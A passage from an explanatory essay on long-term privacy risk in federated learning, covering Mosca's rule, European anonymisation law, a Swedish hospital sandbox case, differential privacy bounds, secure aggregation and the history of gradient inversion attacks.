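Cryptographers have the same problem with quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful one could break some widely used forms of encryption, so an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when such a machine exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for deciding when to change to new encryption. Let $x$ be the number of years for which the data must stay secret, $y$ the number of years needed to change the systems, and $z$ the number of years until the attack works. Protection comes too late if

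$$x + y > z$$

The two periods are added together because an organisation keeps sending data under the old protection until the change is complete. The last of these data leave in year $y$ and must stay secret for another $x$ years. If the attack becomes possible before year $x + y$, it exposes data that are still sensitive.

Suppose the three hospitals must keep diagnoses secret for 30 years and need three years to agree on a new protection, buy it and install it. Suppose also that in 15 years, gradient inversion becomes good enough to recover their patients' records. The secrecy period and the installation time add up to 33 years, far more than 15. Someone who kept an update sent today could read it in year 15, when the diagnoses would be sensitive for another 15 years. An update sent just before the new protection is installed in year three would be exposed for 18 years.

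Even if the hospitals make the change too late to help the patients whose updates they have already sent, they can still protect everyone whose data they use afterward. Each year of delay adds a year of updates to whatever the attacker has kept.

The value of $z$ is the hardest to estimate, but the hospitals do not need an exact date. They only need to decide whether they are confident that the attack will still fail in 33 years. Other organisations face an easier question, as these illustrative figures show:

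| Data | Years of secrecy needed | Years needed to change systems | Period for which the attack must keep failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly shopping records | 2 | 1 | 3 years |
| Diagnoses | 30 | 3 | 33 years |
| Genomes | 80 | 3 | 83 years |

A shop could reasonably rely on a defence that seems secure for three years. Hardly anyone can seriously predict how machine learning will develop over 83 years, so supporters of the second position urge caution with genomes.

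Public authorities also struggle to choose a period. *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning*, a June 2026 report from a Swedish government inquiry into privacy-enhancing technology (Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, 2026), says that officials are unsure when encrypted data count as safe from disclosure. One reason is that it is unclear how far ahead they should judge the risk of someone breaking the encryption, especially as quantum computers develop.

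### How a small yearly chance adds up

Mosca's rule treats the arrival of the attack as a date. An assessor who cannot name one can work with a probability instead. If an attack has a chance $p$ of becoming feasible in any given year, and the years are independent, the probability that it becomes feasible within $T$ years is

$$P(T) = 1 - (1-p)^T$$

An assumed chance of 5% a year gives $1 - 0.95^2 \approx 10\%$ within two years and $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$ within ten. The 5% is illustrative, since nobody has measured such a rate for any attack on federated learning. The next table adds a rate of 1% and a period of 30 years.

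| Period | 1% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2% | 10% |
| 10 years | 10% | 40% |
| 30 years | 26% | 79% |

If an attack has a 1% chance each year of becoming feasible, an operator could almost ignore it over two years, but it has a one-in-four chance of becoming feasible while a diagnosis is still sensitive. Two assessors can therefore agree on the yearly chance and still disagree about the rating, because one is considering the model's lifetime and the other is considering how long the patients' data stays sensitive.

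The formula makes progress look smoother than it is. Research can stall for years and then jump when someone finds a new method, so the years are not independent. The formula also gives only the probability that the attack becomes feasible. For harm to follow, someone must have kept the material and still want to attack it.

### The legal test over time

European data-protection law deals with future attacks in a similar way. It covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007), from the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, explains how to apply this test over time.

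It called the test "a dynamic one" and told organisations to consider both current technology and how it may develop while they process the data. An organisation that intends to store data for one month may be able to assume that identification will not become possible in that time, in which case the data are not personal. An organisation that intends to keep them for ten years should consider identification that becomes possible in the ninth year, which may make them personal data "at that moment".

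The Working Party expected organisations to adapt their protection as technology develops. A hospital can do this for records on its own computers, but not for updates that an outside contractor has kept. A contractor's promise to delete updates after a month helps, but the Working Party also listed breaches of confidentiality and technical failures among the factors to consider. The hospital therefore still has to assess whether the contractor will keep the promise and whether a thief could copy the updates first.

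The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, kept this approach. According to the inquiry, recital 26 of the GDPR covers both the technology available when data is processed and technological development. The inquiry adds that how long an organisation handles the data matters, because a shorter period leaves less opportunity to defeat the protection.

The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), applied the test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. An organisation that regards its model as anonymous must be able to show that the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, and should consider testing how well the model resists such attempts. This matters for federations because a shared model can contain personal data even if no client sent a record. The inquiry warns that, because there are no general guidelines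 for such tests, organisations may alter the data more than necessary or not share them at all.

The law changed again in 2025 and 2026, mainly on whose means count. In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU authority for failing banks. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in draft on 7 July 2026, take account of that ruling. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. On this approach, an update could be anonymous for a contractor that cannot invert it, but become personal data once a company that can invert it buys the contractor's archive. An assessor looking far ahead therefore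 has to consider who may hold the updates in future, as well as future attack methods.

According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), the draft requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant, but it need not be zero. The likelihood may be insignificant if identification is impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost or effort, or is against the law. A contractual ban carries less weight than a legal one, so a federation cannot rely only on its members' agreement not to attack one another.

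The guidelines were open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026) reports that participants at an earlier EDPB event stressed the need for audits and for a new evaluation every two to three years. Regular evaluation suits data that an organisation still controls, but for an update that has left the hospital, it can only show that the risk has grown.

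### The Swedish hospital case

In 2022, two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, asked the country's privacy authority, IMY, how the law applied to their plan to use federated learning to predict whether a heart failure patient would be readmitted within 30 days. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported them. The case became IMY's first regulatory sandbox, an arrangement in which IMY advises on a project instead of policing it. IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) describes the technology and the legal assessment in detail.

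Each provider would train a model on data such as a patient's sex, age and length of stay, and a central server would combine the resulting parameters. The providers set up and tested this system without real patient data.

The two providers had chosen federated learning to avoid giving each other access to patient data. But each would still have the trained shared model and its own training records, and IMY describes two attacks that one provider could attempt against the other using these.

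The first is membership inference:

1. The attacking provider feeds the model records of its own patients, which it knows were in the training data, and invented records, which were not.
2. It uses the model's answers to train a second model to tell the two kinds apart.
3. It applies the second model to further candidate records, to estimate which of them were also in the training data.
4. It removes its own patients from the result. Since there are only two providers, the remaining ones probably belong to the other.

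A successful attack would reveal that a person with certain characteristics has heart failure. The attack works only if the two providers' patients are fairly similar in, for example, age and length of stay.

The second is model inversion, in which the attacker tries to recreate training records from the model's outputs. The attacker starts with a random record and keeps changing its values until the model predicts readmission with near certainty. According to the report, such a record was probably in the training data. This is doubtful because the model should also give a high score to a very ill patient it has never seen, so the attack as described may only show what a typical high-risk patient looks like.

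The providers estimated that an attacker would need specialist knowledge of federated learning, intent and a couple of weeks' work, and even then might not succeed. IMY concluded that it could not rule out the providers gaining access to each other's patient data, and its English summary describes obtaining the data as "possible, albeit cumbersome". IMY therefore treated the exchange of model parameters as a disclosure of personal data, but added that this conclusion does not hold for every form of federated learning.

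IMY thought that each provider probably had a legal basis for training on its own patients' data, but disclosure to the other provider needed a separate one. Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret even between public authorities, and IMY did not examine whether an exception might apply. It suggested several ways to reduce the risk, including simpler models, less training and differential privacy, but the project did not investigate them.

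The case only partly illustrates the second position, because IMY relied on what the providers thought an attacker could do at the time and made no forecast. It still shows how low a regulator may set the threshold for feasibility. "Cannot be ruled out" sounds stricter than the Working Party's view that a merely hypothetical possibility of identification is not enough. But two weeks of a specialist's time is hardly a disproportionate effort, and a large hospital may well employ such a specialist.

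Norway's data-protection authority assessed a similar plan more favourably. In 2022 it worked with banks that wanted to train a joint model to combat money laundering. According to the inquiry, the authority considered the risk of someone reconstructing personal data low, but difficult to judge because the technology was new.

### What happened afterwards

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, use the Swedish project as an example of what can be lost when a risk assessment is uncertain. They write that the project "was not extended" as a result of IMY's review, despite its potential to improve care. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, which develops software for federated learning, so they have an interest in regulators not overrating the risk.

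This account is partly wrong and partly unconfirmed. It gives gradient inversion as the danger IMY identified, but IMY wrote about membership inference and model inversion, which one provider would carry out on the shared model. Evidence that a server cannot invert updates therefore does not address IMY's concern.

They cite only IMY's report for the claim that the project was not extended, and the report's discussion of the outcome mentions no cancellation. The sandbox was temporary and ended with the report, as planned. The participants called it very positive and said the guidance would be useful in their continuing work on AI in healthcare. AI Sweden's *Regulatory Pilot Testbed* mentions neither a continuation nor a cancellation. The inquiry notes that there is usually no information on whether such projects continued.

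The claim may still be true. One author works at AI Sweden, which took part in the project and may know more than it has published. According to *Decentralized AI in Healthcare*, a page on Sahlgrenska's work, the wider project also aimed to train between the regions on real patient data, after a first step with public data. After IMY's assessment, the providers would have needed a legal basis for disclosing secret patient data, and the report did not identify one. The lack of a legal basis could easily have stopped them from training on real data, but no published source confirms that it did.

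Valadi and colleagues also write that the Swedish regulatory attitude has since shifted and that officials increasingly regard federated learning as a way to share data responsibly. Their source is the 2026 government inquiry, not IMY. The inquiry wants public bodies to use more privacy-enhancing technology. It notes that the hospital pilot did not test federated learning together with other protections, and that doing so might have changed the conclusion. But it repeats IMY's concern that a model may retain personal data, and for that reason recommends combining federated learning with other techniques.

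IMY's tone has become more encouraging. In an April 2026 presentation, IMY (2026) said it is good to use privacy-enhancing technologies, in connection with a project on protected areas inside computer processors. IMY's *Vidarebehandling av personuppgifter i vårdnadsärenden för att träna en AI-modell*, on a plan to train a model on child-custody cases, calls synthetic data a privacy-friendly way to reduce the risk. But IMY doubted that either training the model or creating the synthetic data was lawful unless the people concerned could opt out. Neither statement withdraws the 2023 conclusion.

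Other European regulators have also praised federated learning. AEPD's *The Agency and the European Supervisor analyse the benefits and challenges* (2025), which presents a joint report by the Spanish data-protection agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes it as strengthening data protection in sensitive fields such as health. A regulator with that view can still decide that a particular federation discloses personal data.

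### If almost any attack may work one day

The second position has a serious difficulty because almost any attack may work one day. If possibility alone is enough for a high rating, every confidentiality attack that passes the applicability filter ranks near the top, and the rating no longer helps the operator choose among them. Excessive caution can also deprive patients of a useful model.

Rating attacks by what may work within the system's lifetime does not require counting mere possibilities. The Working Party excluded them in 2007, and the EDPB's 2026 draft accepts an insignificant risk. An assessor can apply the same standard by asking what prevents the attack today and whether that obstacle is likely to last. If the attack works but takes a month of computing time, cheaper computers will probably remove the obstacle. If it has never worked on anything like the system being assessed,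 and nobody can explain how it might, a high rating has little support.

Valadi and colleagues raise a more fundamental problem, which is that an update may not contain enough information to reconstruct the data at all, whereas an attacker with an encrypted message lacks only the key. When many different images would produce nearly the same update, they argue, no improvement in the search can show which one the client used. If that is true of a given system, $z$ in Mosca's rule is infinite and the data are safe however long they stay sensitive.

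Whether an attack will work in the future depends on what else attackers will know as well as on their methods. Suppose an update reveals only that the average age of three patients is 60. No computer, however fast, can work out the three ages from that. But if the attacker later learns from another source that two of the patients were 50 and 58, the third must have been 3 × 60 − 50 − 58 = 72. A leak elsewhere can supply this missing information decades after the update.

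Valadi and colleagues accept a version of this limit. Their conclusions do not cover attackers who already know what the clients' data typically look like, and they warn that common systems for medical imaging resemble the ones they found vulnerable. They also tested only image models, so the results may not transfer to tables of patient data like those in the Swedish project.

An assessor can include the doubt about missing information in the yearly-chance calculation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attack is impossible in principle, and otherwise a 5% chance each year that it becomes feasible. The probability of a feasible attack is then half the earlier figure, about 20% within ten years and 39% within 30, and it can never exceed 50%. If ten years pass without success, the assessor should also become more doubtful that the attack is possible at all. The probability that it is possible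 falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95^{10}}{0.5 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.5} \approx 37\%$$

A long period of failed attempts is therefore a good reason to lower a rating, so the objection that the second position can only raise ratings is mistaken. These percentages are again illustrative.

An attack's rating can also depend on how long the data stays sensitive. A gradient inversion attack may deserve a low rating against shopping records that lose their sensitivity in two years, but a high one against genomes, which stay sensitive for much longer.

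Operators can shorten some of these periods. The three hospitals could require their contractor to delete each update as soon as it has been combined with the others, which would leave less for a later attacker to find. They could also prepare a stronger protection in advance, so that installing it takes months instead of three years. But they cannot check that the contractor has deleted everything, and even if they could switch to the stronger protection immediately, they would still need the attack to fail for 30 years.

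## Protections that do not depend on predicting attacks

Supporters of the third position would start with protections whose mathematical guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, so that they don't have to predict attacks. An operator who rates attacks by what works today has to trust that next year's will be similar, and one who looks 30 years ahead has to guess what researchers will invent.

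In *Privacy attacks in federated learning*, NIST and the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation distinguish input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy means that nobody can read the clients' updates during training, and output privacy means that the finished model does not reveal its training data. Cryptography can provide input privacy. The main method for output privacy is differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about a training record. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that this limit holds regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing power.

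### Differential privacy

A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record. For every such pair, and for every set $S$ of possible results, the procedure must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The privacy budget, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), limits how far the two probabilities can differ. The number $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, often 0.00001 or less. Smaller values mean stronger protection.

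In a federation, the server can shorten long updates, as in norm bounding, and then add random noise to the sum of all the updates. The length limit keeps any one client from moving the sum very far, and the noise hides a movement of that size.

Nothing that anyone does with the result afterwards can weaken the guarantee. Suppose an attacker applies some method $A$ to the finished model and hopes for an answer in a set $T$. Let $S$ be the set of models for which $A$ gives such an answer. The definition holds for every set of models, including $S$, so the attacker's chances of success on $D$ and $D'$ obey the same inequality with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. This is true for any method, including one invented in 2050, so the hospitals do not need to estimate the date $z$ in Mosca's rule for the released model.

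The same argument applies to synthetic data. If a hospital trains its generative model with differential privacy, it can release as many synthetic records as it likes without weakening the privacy guarantee.

Noise also helps when an attacker has facts leaked from elsewhere. In the earlier example, an attacker who knew the ages of two patients, 50 and 58, used the average age of all three to work out that the third was 72. If noise had changed the published average from 60 to 63, the same calculation would have given 3 × 63 − 50 − 58 = 81.

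### The limit on membership inference

A membership inference attacker looks at the model and answers yes or no for a given record. Let $S$ be the set of models for which the attacker answers yes, and let $D$ contain the record while $D'$ does not. Then $\Pr[M(D) \in S]$ is the true-positive rate (TPR), the chance of a yes when the record was there. $\Pr[M(D') \in S]$ is the false-positive rate (FPR), the chance of a yes when it was not. Putting these into the definition gives the limit that *That which we call private* (2019) uses:

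$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR} + \delta$$

Applying the definition to the attacker's "no" answers gives another limit:

$$\text{TPR} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \text{FPR} - \delta)$$

Both always hold, so the lower one counts. For an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, with $\delta$ close to zero, they give these caps:

| Epsilon | Highest possible true-positive rate |
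|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

Random guessing would succeed 1% of the time, so at an epsilon of 1 the model hardly helps the attacker. An epsilon of 8 puts no useful limit on the attacker's success rate.

How confident an attacker can become also depends on their prior knowledge. A bound in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) implies that seeing the model can multiply the odds that a record was in the training data by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With an epsilon of 1, an attacker who is initially 50% confident that a record was included can become at most 73% confident, and one who starts at 1% can reach only 2.7%. With an epsilon of 8, the attacker who starts at 1% can reach 97%.

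However, a large epsilon can make protection look weaker than it is. Training usually adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which satisfies a series of epsilon and delta pairs, and the complete series gives a tighter limit on attack success than any single pair. Gomez and colleagues examine an image classifier with an epsilon of 8. At a 10% false-positive rate, the single pair allows a true-positive rate above 99.9%, but the complete series allows at most 61%. At a 1% false-positive rate, their summary of the series gives a limit of about 22%.

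The 2020 US Census is a more extreme case, with a published epsilon of 19.61. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at a 1% false-positive rate the census guarantee is as strong as an epsilon of about 4.25, which caps the true-positive rate at about 70%. An operator should therefore ask a supplier for the complete curve as well as epsilon.

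### A record, a person or an institution

An epsilon means little until the operator specifies whether $D$ and $D'$ differ in one record, all of one person's data, or one institution's whole dataset.

If a patient has five records and the guarantee is an epsilon of 1 per record, removing the patient takes five steps. Each step can multiply a probability by up to $e$, so the patient's epsilon is 5. At a 1% false-positive rate, the cap on an attack's true-positive rate rises from 2.7% for one record to 99% for the patient.

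*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains that protecting a whole user is the natural choice on phones because each device usually holds one person's data. Protecting a whole patient is harder across hospitals, since the same patient may have records at several of them. Protecting a whole hospital is harder still. In the three-hospital federation, the noise would have to hide whether the hospital with 60% of the records took part, and the model would learn very little.

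Some organisations limit the guarantee to a fixed period. Google's Environmental Insights Explorer, which publishes statistics on how people travel, has an epsilon of 2 per user per week, according to the blog *Ted is writing things*. The weekly budgets add up, so someone who contributes for a year has a total epsilon of up to 104 by simple addition.

### Secure aggregation

*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes how Google's original secure aggregation protocol lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so all the masks cancel in the sum.

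In the three-hospital example, the hospitals' weighted values are 0.1, 0.6 and 1.8. Suppose the first and second hospitals share the mask 5, the first and third share −3, and the second and third share 4:

| Hospital | Calculation | Server receives |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 + 5 − 3 | 2.1 |
| Second | 0.6 − 5 + 4 | −0.4 |
| Third | 1.8 + 3 − 4 | 0.8 |
| Sum | | 2.5 |

The server obtains the correct new value of 2.5 but cannot recover any hospital's contribution. Real masks are much larger random numbers. Clients also give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets, so the remaining clients can remove the masks of a client that drops out.

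The sum can still reveal something, especially when there are few clients. With two hospitals, each can subtract its own contribution and obtain the other's. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) measured membership inference by its AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Secure aggregation greatly reduced the AUC, from 0.906 to 0.609, but the attack still did better than guessing.

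Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a server that breaks the protocol can get around secure aggregation by sending clients different versions of the model, however many clients take part. Clients can counter this by checking that they all received the same version. The server can also tamper with the finished model, which standard secure aggregation does not prevent (*When the Aggregator Cheats*, 2026).

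Some federations accept the privacy risk that their protections leave. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a project in which pharmaceutical companies combined secure aggregation with legal controls. A member could still discover that someone had trained on a particular sample, but if every company took part in every round, the member could not tell which one. This may be enough for companies guarding trade secrets, but hiding which hospital a diagnosis came from does little to protect the patient.

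### Homomorphic encryption and its lifetime

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Each client encrypts its update, the server adds the encrypted updates without access to any unencrypted numbers, and whoever holds the key decrypts the total. But if all clients hold the same key, one dishonest client can decrypt any of the others' updates it obtains.

Neither technique reduces what the finished model reveals about its training data, so anyone who receives the model can still try membership inference or training-data extraction. Both techniques also depend on mathematical problems that nobody can yet solve quickly. A server can store masked or encrypted updates until someone can, so Mosca's rule applies fully to both techniques.

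Many versions of secure aggregation create their masks with elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. *Efficient Full-Stack Private Federated Deep Learning with Post-Quantum Security* (2025) rebuilds secure aggregation with methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Google has a new protocol based instead on lattices, which are regular patterns of points. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes its use for statistics from Android phones. The common forms of homomorphic encryption also rely on lattice problems.

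Confidence in lattice-based cryptography fell slightly on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published a method found by one of its Claude models. In theory, the method solves an important lattice problem faster on a quantum computer than researchers had thought possible. According to Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers calls the method "galactic" because it would need an impractically large amount of computation at the sizes now in use. The group recommends continuing the move to quantum-safe encryption.

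Faulty designs may be the more immediate danger. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published cryptographic constructions. Every failure was in what the designers had built on top of the hard problem. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that such stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. This is true of future systems, but it does not protect a hospital's old updates that someone has already archived.

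### The Swedish cardiovascular comparison

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) compared the options on Swedish health records. They used data on 660,427 people to predict who would have a heart attack or heart failure within four years. For the federated tests, they split the records among four clients, one for each of four counties, and trained for 250 rounds. Two companies each ran a client on their own cloud service, so the updates crossed the public internet, but no hospital took part.

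They trained a small neural network with 66 parameters and a simpler statistical model, logistic regression, with 11. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who fell ill above a randomly chosen person who did not.

| Training | AUC, neural network | AUC, logistic regression | Time, neural network | Time, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.672 | 0.670 | 7 seconds | 3 seconds |
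| Plain federated | 0.680 | 0.663 | 10 h 29 min | 20 min |
| With differential privacy | 0.657 | 0.623 | 17 h 25 min | 19 min |
| With homomorphic encryption | 0.686 | 0.664 | 17 h 42 min | 19 min |

Homomorphic encryption did not reduce accuracy. Differential privacy lowered the AUC moderately, but it reduced the number of people the models flagged much more. The plain federated neural network flagged about 18% of those who fell ill, and the one with differential privacy flagged about 8%. For logistic regression, the share fell from 20% to 2%.

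The training times are difficult to interpret. With the neural network, encryption and decryption took a client about 0.02 seconds per round, or five seconds over the whole training, so they cannot account for an extra seven hours. Training with differential privacy, which involves no encryption, took almost as long. Most of the delay probably came from communication or the machines.

The privacy settings are a bigger problem. The neural network used an epsilon of 1 and the logistic regression an epsilon of 10,000, which guarantees practically nothing. The paper gives no total epsilon for the 250 rounds. If the epsilon of 1 applies to each round, the total by simple addition is 250, which is no real guarantee either. The logistic regression therefore lost accuracy without gaining meaningful protection. Each client also added its own noise, which generally reduces accuracy more than adding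 noise once to the sum. These results show that differential privacy can work very badly in a small federation, but they are a poor estimate of how much accuracy a well-designed version would lose.

Sharma and colleagues consider homomorphic encryption the more practical choice for their case. They compared the two methods on accuracy and time, but the methods protect different things. Homomorphic encryption hides the updates from the server, but it would not have addressed IMY's concern about what each of the two Swedish hospitals could learn from the shared model.

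### Epsilon in production

Google's Gboard keyboard shows what a very large federation can achieve. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report the budgets of two English language models in a related measure, written $\rho$, in which smaller is again better. A standard formula converts it:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

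With $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the existing production model has a $\rho$ of 0.641 and an epsilon of about 8.3, and the new model has a $\rho$ of 0.215 and an epsilon of about 4.7. The guarantee covers everything one device contributes to training. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new model did as well as the existing one on measures such as typing speed.

Xu's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* gives the usual convention that an epsilon of 10 is reasonable and an epsilon of 1 is strong. Both Gboard models fall between the two. Based on a single epsilon-delta pair, even the new model's epsilon of 4.7 would allow an attack a true-positive rate of 99% at a 1% false-positive rate. If the full privacy curve matches that of ordinary Gaussian noise, the true-positive rate at that false-positive rate is capped at about 12% for the old model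 and 5% for the new one, which is useful protection.

In the new system, phones also send encrypted training data instead of updates. Google's servers process the data in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that the operator cannot look into. Outsiders can inspect the programs that are allowed to run there. The keys expire after a set time, though the system enforces this only on a "best-effort basis". Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding ways to spy on such hardware. Someone who copied the uploads and later broke the encryption would have the training data, and the noise in the finished model would not protect it. The uploads therefore need protection for as long as the data stay sensitive, even though the guarantee for the model lasts forever.

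### Lost accuracy and loose budgets

The most common objection to differential privacy is that it makes models worse. Gomez and colleagues reproduce results for a standard set of small photographs:

| Epsilon | Accuracy, trained from scratch | Accuracy, pre-trained on other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 73.5% | 96.1% |
| 8 | 81.4% | 96.7% |

Pre-training almost eliminates the loss of accuracy, because the model then has much less to learn from the private data. But the privacy guarantee does not cover the pre-training data, and a federation studying a rare disease may not find a suitable dataset for pre-training.

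Critics also object that operators who want accurate models choose privacy budgets (epsilon) too large to guarantee much. The standard guarantee, however, allows for an attacker who knows every training record except one. A more realistic attacker may know only a pool of candidates from which the operator drew the training data at random. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) proves that a procedure can satisfy no finite epsilon and still limit this attacker to a success rate of two in three.

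This reply is a good reason not to panic about an epsilon of 8, but it depends on predicting what attackers will know. That weakens the case for the third position, whose main advantage was that the operator did not need to make such a prediction.

### Weaker guarantees against poisoning

Differential privacy also gives some protection against poisoning, because it limits how far one client can change the result. If $p$ is the probability that honest training produces an unacceptable model, then with $k$ malicious clients, and ignoring $\delta$, that probability is at most

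$$e^{k\varepsilon}\,p$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.1% and the guarantee is an epsilon of 1 per client. An attacker with one client can raise the probability to at most 0.27%, with three to 2% and with five to 15%. With seven, the formula gives more than 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the attacker. At Gboard's epsilon of 4.7, this happens with two phones. The complete curve gives a useful limit for slightly more phones, but for far fewer than the 100,000 that correspond to Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit of 0.01%. An attacker with that many phones might still fail, but the operator again has to rely on tests.

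The unit of the guarantee also matters, because if it covers single records, a dishonest hospital with 100 records counts as 100 attackers. If clients add their own noise, as in the Swedish comparison, a dishonest one can leave it out and send anything.

Secure aggregation can make poisoning harder to detect, because the server sees only the sum of the updates and cannot check each one. *PRoVeFL* (2026) addresses this by running poisoning-resistant rules on protected updates. Its privacy proof assumes that an attacker controls only one of the servers involved, and the operator has to judge whether that assumption holds.

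### Choosing epsilon

Differential privacy can spare an operator from predicting methods of attack, but someone still has to choose epsilon, and that choice requires applying the five criteria again.

Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 people and wants to know which 600 of them were patients in the training data. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attacker wrongly names 994 people. With an epsilon of 1, the attacker can expect to correctly name at most 16 patients, so under 2% of the names are right. With an epsilon of 4, the attacker can expect to correctly name at most 328, or about a quarter of all the names. That list might be useless to a blackmailer, but a company selling dubious remedies might buy it. The operator therefore has to consider what the list is worth to likely attackers when deciding whether an epsilon of 4 is acceptable.

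Lifetime matters because privacy budgets add up. If the hospitals train a new model on the same patients every year, with an epsilon of 1 each time, the total after ten years is 10 by simple addition, so they have to decide at the start how many models they will want. Applicability matters because membership reveals a diagnosis only if the training data are limited to a particular group of patients. A federation whose data cover the whole population can accept a larger epsilon for this attack.

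The first two positions disagree here too. An operator who chooses 8 because known attacks do badly against it is rating attacks by what works today, while one who insists on 1 because the diagnoses will be sensitive for 30 years gives up accuracy to protect against attacks that may never come.

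## How the feasibility of these attacks has changed

The first two positions differ mainly over how often an attack that fails today works a few years later. Gradient inversion and training-data extraction each have several years of results that can be used to check this. Gradient inversion has progressed less on images than early results suggested it would, and far more on text. Extraction has gone from recovering isolated passages to recovering nearly complete books.

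### How gradient inversion works

In the simplest case, the client has taken a single training step, so its update is a gradient, $g^*$. The attacker, who also has the model from which the client started, searches for data that would have produced the same gradient:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\ d\big(\nabla_\theta L_\theta(x, y),\ g^*\big)$$

Here $x$ is the attacker's guess, $y$ is its label (such as "cat"), $L_\theta$ is the error of the model with parameters $\theta$, and $d$ measures how far apart two gradients are. The attacker usually starts with random noise, calculates the gradient that noise would produce, and adjusts the noise slightly to bring that gradient closer to $g^*$. After thousands of adjustments, the noise may have turned into the client's picture.

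An attacker's reconstruction may differ from the real data yet produce nearly the same gradient. Suppose a tiny model predicts a patient's risk from age $x$ as $wx + b$. For one patient, the gradient for $b$ is an error term $e$, and the gradient for $w$ is $e$ times the age. A server that receives 0.2 and 12 can divide 12 by 0.2 to get the age, 60. If the update adds the gradients of a second patient, aged 30 with an error term of 0.1, the server receives 0.3 and 15. Dividing these gives 50, which is neither patient's age, and many other pairs of patients would produce the same two numbers. A real network's gradient contains millions of numbers, but a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels also has about 150,000 unknown colour values.

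### Attacks on images since 2019

Valadi and colleagues trace the attack to Zhu and colleagues, who demonstrated it in 2019 on simple networks such as LeNet, an early classifier with few layers. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues recovered larger pictures from ResNets, which have many more layers. They compared the directions of the two gradients and favoured smooth pictures, in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Yin and colleagues reconstructed batches of pictures in 2021. In 2022, Dimitrov and colleagues recovered data from updates built up over several passes through clients' data.

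In some of the strongest results, the attacker had extra help. GradViT (2022) reconstructed 224 × 224 pixel images, but it used statistics from a second, pretrained network to steer the reconstruction towards realistic images. In other attacks, the server alters the model. It can insert a very wide layer in which some neurons respond to only one of the client's training examples. The division used in the age example then recovers that training example exactly. Clients can detect such changes if they inspect the model or the gradients.

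Valadi and colleagues attribute most of the progress to assumptions of this kind. The objective itself, they write, has hardly changed in seven years.

### Modern image models mostly resist

Their own study, which first appeared in August 2025 and has since been revised, examines what an honest-but-curious server can do without such help. It does not cover attacks that rely on altered models or on learned knowledge of what the pictures look like, and it does not cover text or tables. The other conditions favour the attacker, who knows the labels and receives the result of a single training step, which in most tests uses a single picture.

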